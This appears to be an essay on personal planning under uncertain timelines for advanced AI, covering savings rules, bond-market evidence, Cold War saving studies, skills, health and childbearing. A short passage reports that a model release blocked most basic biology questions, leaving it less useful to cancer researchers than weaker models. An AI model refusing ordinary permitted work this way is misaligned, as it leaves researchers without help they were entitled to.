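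One person's experience is weak evidence, and some experiments suggest the opposite. In *Mindfulness Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance* (2018), Hafenbrack and Vohs found that people who had just done a short mindfulness exercise were less keen to start a task, partly because they were thinking less about the future. Once they began, they did it about as well as others. This gives some support to the charge of quietism, since influencing AI policy consists mostly of dull tasks that citizens must start on their own initiative. But the effect came right after the exercise, and participants had little reason to care about the trivial tasks.

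The charge is fairest against Heidegger. In the speech on releasement, he said that no statesman, scientist or conference could brake or direct the course of history in the atomic age. Anyone who believed him would have seen no reason to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons. Yet the main treaty against their spread came into force fifteen years after the speech, and governments have since largely stopped testing them.

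The Stoics are harder to accuse of neglecting public duty. Marcus Aurelius, who ruled the Roman Empire in the second century, told himself in his private notebook that three things in the present were enough: to judge clearly, to act for the common good, and to accept what lay outside his control. He wrote parts of the notebook while commanding an army. For him, living in the present meant doing the public task at hand properly without worrying about the next one. Someone drafting rules for AI inspections can work the same way, and will probably draft them better than a colleague who keeps stopping to imagine the end of the world.

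Setiya allows for this too. He gives living a decent life as an example of an atelic activity, and a decent life may well include campaigning. He doesn't think Mill was wrong to want reform. He also grants that when conditions are bad enough, the best life might be devoted entirely to helping others.

Calm can still turn into numbness. Thomson observes that many people have stopped noticing the threat of nuclear war, although their safety still depends on the good sense of a few governments. He thinks some anxiety about it should remain. Worry is useful when it leads someone to check whether a danger has grown, or to write to her representative as she promised. Once she has done these things, more worry achieves nothing, and Killingsworth and Gilbert's figures suggest that it makes her miserable.

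How much attention a person should give AI depends on what she can change. A citizen who spends two hours a week on it, reading, voting carefully and attending hearings, still has about 110 waking hours for everything else. The head of an AI company and a president who can sign a treaty can change far more, so they don't have the same reason to think about other things.

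## Planning a life when the arrival of advanced AI is uncertain

Someone who spends only two hours a week on AI still has to decide how much to pay into a pension this month. Saving, learning a trade, looking after one's health and having children all take decades to bring their benefits. The philosophers' advice to focus on what one is doing doesn't settle any of these decisions, because a person can be as attentive when planning for retirement as when cooking supper.

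Forecasts from 2026 are too far apart for anyone to plan around a single date. Rodriguez reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027. Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when a single system will be able to pass for human under hostile questioning, handle general robotic tasks and do well on a set of knowledge tests. In late July 2026 their median forecast was October 2032, meaning that as a group they thought a later date as likely as an earlier one. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, the computer scientist Emma Pierson says that most of the AI experts in a survey she advised expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

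Wealth or catastrophe might also follow years after any of these events, or never. A woman who is 35 today will retire in the mid-2050s. Her plans have to work whether AI transforms the world before she is 40 or has changed it little by the time she retires.

### Why both wealth and doom are reasons to spend

Economists have a rule for how much interest people need before they will lend money instead of spending it. Suppose a woman expects to consume 1% more next year than this year, and that γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 2. An extra dollar next year will then do her about 2% less good than a dollar today. If she is also impatient, and counts next year's benefits for 1% less simply because they come later, she will lend only at 3% or more. If there is a 5% chance that she will die before she gets the money back, she needs about 8%. In general,

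r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

where r is the *real interest rate* (the rate after inflation), ρ is impatience, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption and δ is the yearly risk of death.

People who expect AI to make them rich and people who expect it to kill them therefore have the same reason to spend sooner, because saved money would do them less good. If everyone expected consumption to grow by 10% a year, the rate in this example would be about 21%. If they expected ordinary growth of 1% and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, it would be about 13%.

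One saver can't change the market rate, but she can use the rule to plan her spending, which should grow by about (r − ρ − δ)/γ a year. The table applies this to a woman of 35 who earns $50,000 a year until she is 65 and then receives a state pension of $20,000 a year. She lives to 90 unless a catastrophe comes first. Her savings earn 3% after inflation (r), her impatience (ρ) is 1% and γ is 2.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of reaching 65 without one | Yearly change in her spending | What she should save at 35 |
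|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | +1% | $16,000 |
| 1% | 74% | +0.5% | $12,100 |
| 2% | 55% | none | $8,000 |
| 3% | 40% | −0.5% | $3,800 |
| 4% | 29% | −1% | nothing |

Even someone who thinks she has only a 40% chance of reaching retirement should save some money. The model also leaves out job loss. If AI takes her job when she is 40 and the new wealth goes to other people, she will need her savings much earlier than she planned.

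### What a mistake would cost

Suppose the woman estimates the risk at 2% a year and saves $8,000 a year, which lets her spend about $42,000 a year for life. Then she reads an alarming forecast and stops saving. The next table shows how much she would have to live on if neither wealth nor catastrophe arrived.

| What she does from 35 | Savings at 65 | Yearly income after 65, with pension |
|---|---|---|
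| Saves $8,000 a year throughout | $381,000 | $41,900 |
| Saves half as much for ten years, then $8,000 | $298,000 | $37,100 |
| Saves nothing for ten years, then $8,000 | $215,000 | $32,300 |
| Never saves again | none | $20,000 |

If she stops saving for ten years, she has an extra $80,000 to spend, but her retirement income is about $9,500 a year lower for 25 years. To make up the loss, she would have to save about $14,200 a year from the age of 45 instead of $8,000. If she keeps saving and a catastrophe comes when she is 45, she will have gone without that $80,000 needlessly.

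A dollar also matters more to her when she has less to live on. With the same γ and impatience, stopping for ten years is worthwhile only if she puts the chance of living through retirement and needing the money below about 31%. Few people who worry about AI are that sure it will kill them or make everyone rich.

Savings might still be useful if AI creates a lot of wealth. They wouldn't be if governments shared that wealth widely, but in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca considers a future in which each person's share depends on how much wealth they already hold when AI arrives. That would be a reason to save more now, and to own stock in companies rather than keep everything in cash.

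### What bond markets reveal

If investors expected AI to bring abundance or extinction soon, they would demand high interest on long-term loans. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted in 2023 that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away or that investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They later compared countries and found that real interest rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth, which is consistent with their reasoning. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative link.

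Federal Reserve officials have debated how AI will affect interest rates, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026). In March 2026, Halperin was still trying to explain why rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

One possible reason, raised as an objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that growth takes different forms. If AI gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar in 2045 will be worth less to them. But if it offers a treatment that adds twenty healthy years, they may value that dollar more and save for the treatment.

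*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond markets react to news about AI. The latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term interest rates fell after these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took the releases as a sign that abundance or doom was closer. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi found a similar fall using only releases from 2023 and 2024.

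To check whether this was chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year as the real releases, and measured the change in rates around each set. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the real fall had a *p*-value of about 4%, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For a window of 30 days the *p*-value was 13%, so that result could easily be chance. Rates fell most clearly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner, and showed no significant change around the other 13.

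This is fairly good evidence that investors pay attention to AI, but what they believe about it is much harder to determine. Under the simple rule, a fall in interest rates means people expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. If each of the 30 releases had a separate effect of this size, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, roughly the normal growth rate of consumption per person in a rich country. It is hard to believe that improvements in AI made investors so pessimistic.

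A change in the chance of extinction can't be the whole explanation either. Extinction would make ordinary bonds and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in its likelihood shouldn't affect the price of one relative to the other. For bonds of nine years or longer, that relative price did change around the time of the releases, though the result was only marginally significant.

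The distribution of wealth may explain more. If AI enriches people who own shares and threatens the incomes of those who hold safe bonds, the bondholders will want to save more, and interest rates can fall even as the economy grows quickly. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate drops almost to zero. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that long-term rates fall after companies release models whose weights they keep private, but rise after releases of models that anyone can download. Investors may care about who will own the gains from AI as well as how large they will be.

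A household can't tell from the bond market when advanced AI will arrive. Low interest rates might mean that nothing dramatic is coming, or that investors expect an enormous boom that will bring many people little benefit.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans polled by Gallup said there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years. Someone who thought the chance was even, and expected to die in the war, would have put their yearly risk of dying in it at about 6.7%. By the rule above, the woman of 35 should not have saved anything at that level of risk.

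The economist Joel Slemrod spent a decade studying whether fear of nuclear war reduced saving. *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod 1982) found that Americans had saved considerably less when the threat seemed greater, though he did not regard his tests as conclusive. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod 1986) tried several measures of the threat, including the Doomsday Clock, on which a group of scientists shows how close to catastrophe it thinks the world is. But many other things changed between 1945 and the 1980s, including taxes, pensions and the age of the population, and any of these changes might have coincided with changes in the clock.

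Comparing countries avoids some of that problem. Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, used surveys from nineteen rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Private saving was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10% higher. This difference seems too large to be caused by fear alone. By 1989 the share of frightened Americans had fallen from 52% to 29%. If the 10% means percentage points, that fall should have raised private saving by about nine points, but Americans saved less at the end of the 1980s than in 1983.

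The best evidence comes from surveys of individuals. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) analysed telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, even after the researchers allowed for many differences in income, background and psychology. Fear may not have caused the difference, since people who feel that their lives are out of their control might both fear war and save less. But the result fits the rule and suggests that some people change their plans because of a danger they can't control.

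The war they feared didn't come. A 35-year-old who stopped saving in 1983 turned 65 in 2013 and needed a pension. The fear wasn't necessarily foolish, since the world may have been lucky. But someone can overestimate a danger along with half the country and still face the financial consequences alone.

### Learning a skill that may not last

Training pays off sooner than a pension, but AI threatens it more directly. The table compares two courses for someone with thirty years of work ahead. A two-year course costs $60,000, including lost pay, and then raises earnings by $12,000 a year. A short course costs $10,000 and raises earnings by $4,000 a year from the start. The figures show what the extra earnings are worth today, assuming 3% interest and a chance each year that AI makes the skill worthless.

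| Yearly chance that AI makes the skill worthless | Two-year course, cost $60,000 | Short course, cost $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $212,000 | $78,000 |
| 10% | $62,000 | $27,000 |
| 20% | $25,000 | $14,000 |

If the risk is 10% a year, a skill has about an even chance of lasting six and a half years, a little longer than the time left until the Metaculus date. The long course would then barely cover its cost, while the short one would still be worth much more than it cost. A person who loves the subject has another reason to take the long course. Employers also may not adopt a machine as soon as it can do a job.

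Strad, the graduate who took up meditation, decided that skills were still worth learning because there was time to use them before AI caught up. That is a good reason to learn skills that become useful quickly, but it would be a poor reason to start ten years of medical training.

Strad had dreaded being laid off and having to leave San Francisco, and now tries to enjoy the job and the city while they last. This is sensible, and it doesn't rule out preparing for the loss. After three years of saving $8,000 a year, the woman in the example could live for almost seven months without a salary. Savings like these make it easier to stay calm about losing a job, and meditation can't replace them because she would still have to pay rent.

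### Staying alive in the meantime

Good health is worth having whether AI arrives early, late or not at all. Suppose a fifty-year-old with thirty years left can cut her chance of dying in the next decade from 5% to 4% by exercising and taking her blood-pressure tablets. With ordinary medicine, that one percentage point is worth about 0.3 years of life. If she would also have a 10% chance, after surviving the decade, of living for the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, it is worth about 1.7 years. The hope of a very long life is a reason for her to save less, because money may be useless to her later, but to look after her health more, because she can benefit only if she is alive.

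It would be a mistake to put off treatment in the hope that AI will soon provide something better. At twenty, Pierson learned that she carried a mutation giving her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. One of her early mentors was Amodei, who predicts that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%. At 35, a few weeks before she wrote her essay, she had her ovaries removed. The operation brought on menopause immediately and left her unable to conceive naturally. She thinks AI will eventually help to cure cancer, but she wasn't willing to risk her life on a cure arriving in time.

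Yet she wants more powerful AI to come later. She explains that researchers can let a program play chess against itself millions of times, but they can't experiment freely on cancer patients, and clinical trials take years however capable the AI is. Scientists have also barely begun to use the AI they already have. She adds that the dangers of AI can also slow the search for a cure. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so it blocked most basic questions about biology. For a while, the model was less useful to cancer researchers than weaker models were.

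Her choice may be in her own interest. Suppose AI would remove a 0.5% yearly risk of dying from cancer. A three-year delay would then raise her chance of dying by about 1.5 percentage points, and she would still gain if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. Since she doubts that the cure would arrive so soon, she expects to lose even less. A patient with a year to live who shared Amodei's hopes could reasonably disagree with her. AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) reports that Pierson would also wait longer for medical progress if that gave society more time to deal with the effects of AI on work, inequality, surveillance, war and people's sense of meaning.

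### Whether to have children

In *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, Shapira talks with Jess and Sophie, two Hollywood producers who lost their jobs early in the spread of AI, about whether it is still a good time to have children. The answer depends partly on the yearly risk of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the risk is 1% a year, a child born now has about an 83% chance of reaching 18 without a catastrophe. At 5% a year, the chance is about 40%.

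Parents have faced odds like these before. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before they were five. Their example is only partly reassuring, because most of those parents had little control over how many children they had. People who can choose may disagree about whether it is good to give a child a happy life that ends at ten, or wrong to expose her to the danger at all. Someone who thinks the risk is small doesn't have to settle that question, just as parents don't have to settle it before driving their children to school.

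Hope can distort the decision as much as fear. A couple might delay having children because they expect AI to make the world safer and richer, or to bring medicine that lets people have children at seventy. If they are wrong, they can't make up for the delay as a late saver can. A woman who is 35 now and waits until the Metaculus date will be about 41, and may no longer be able to conceive.
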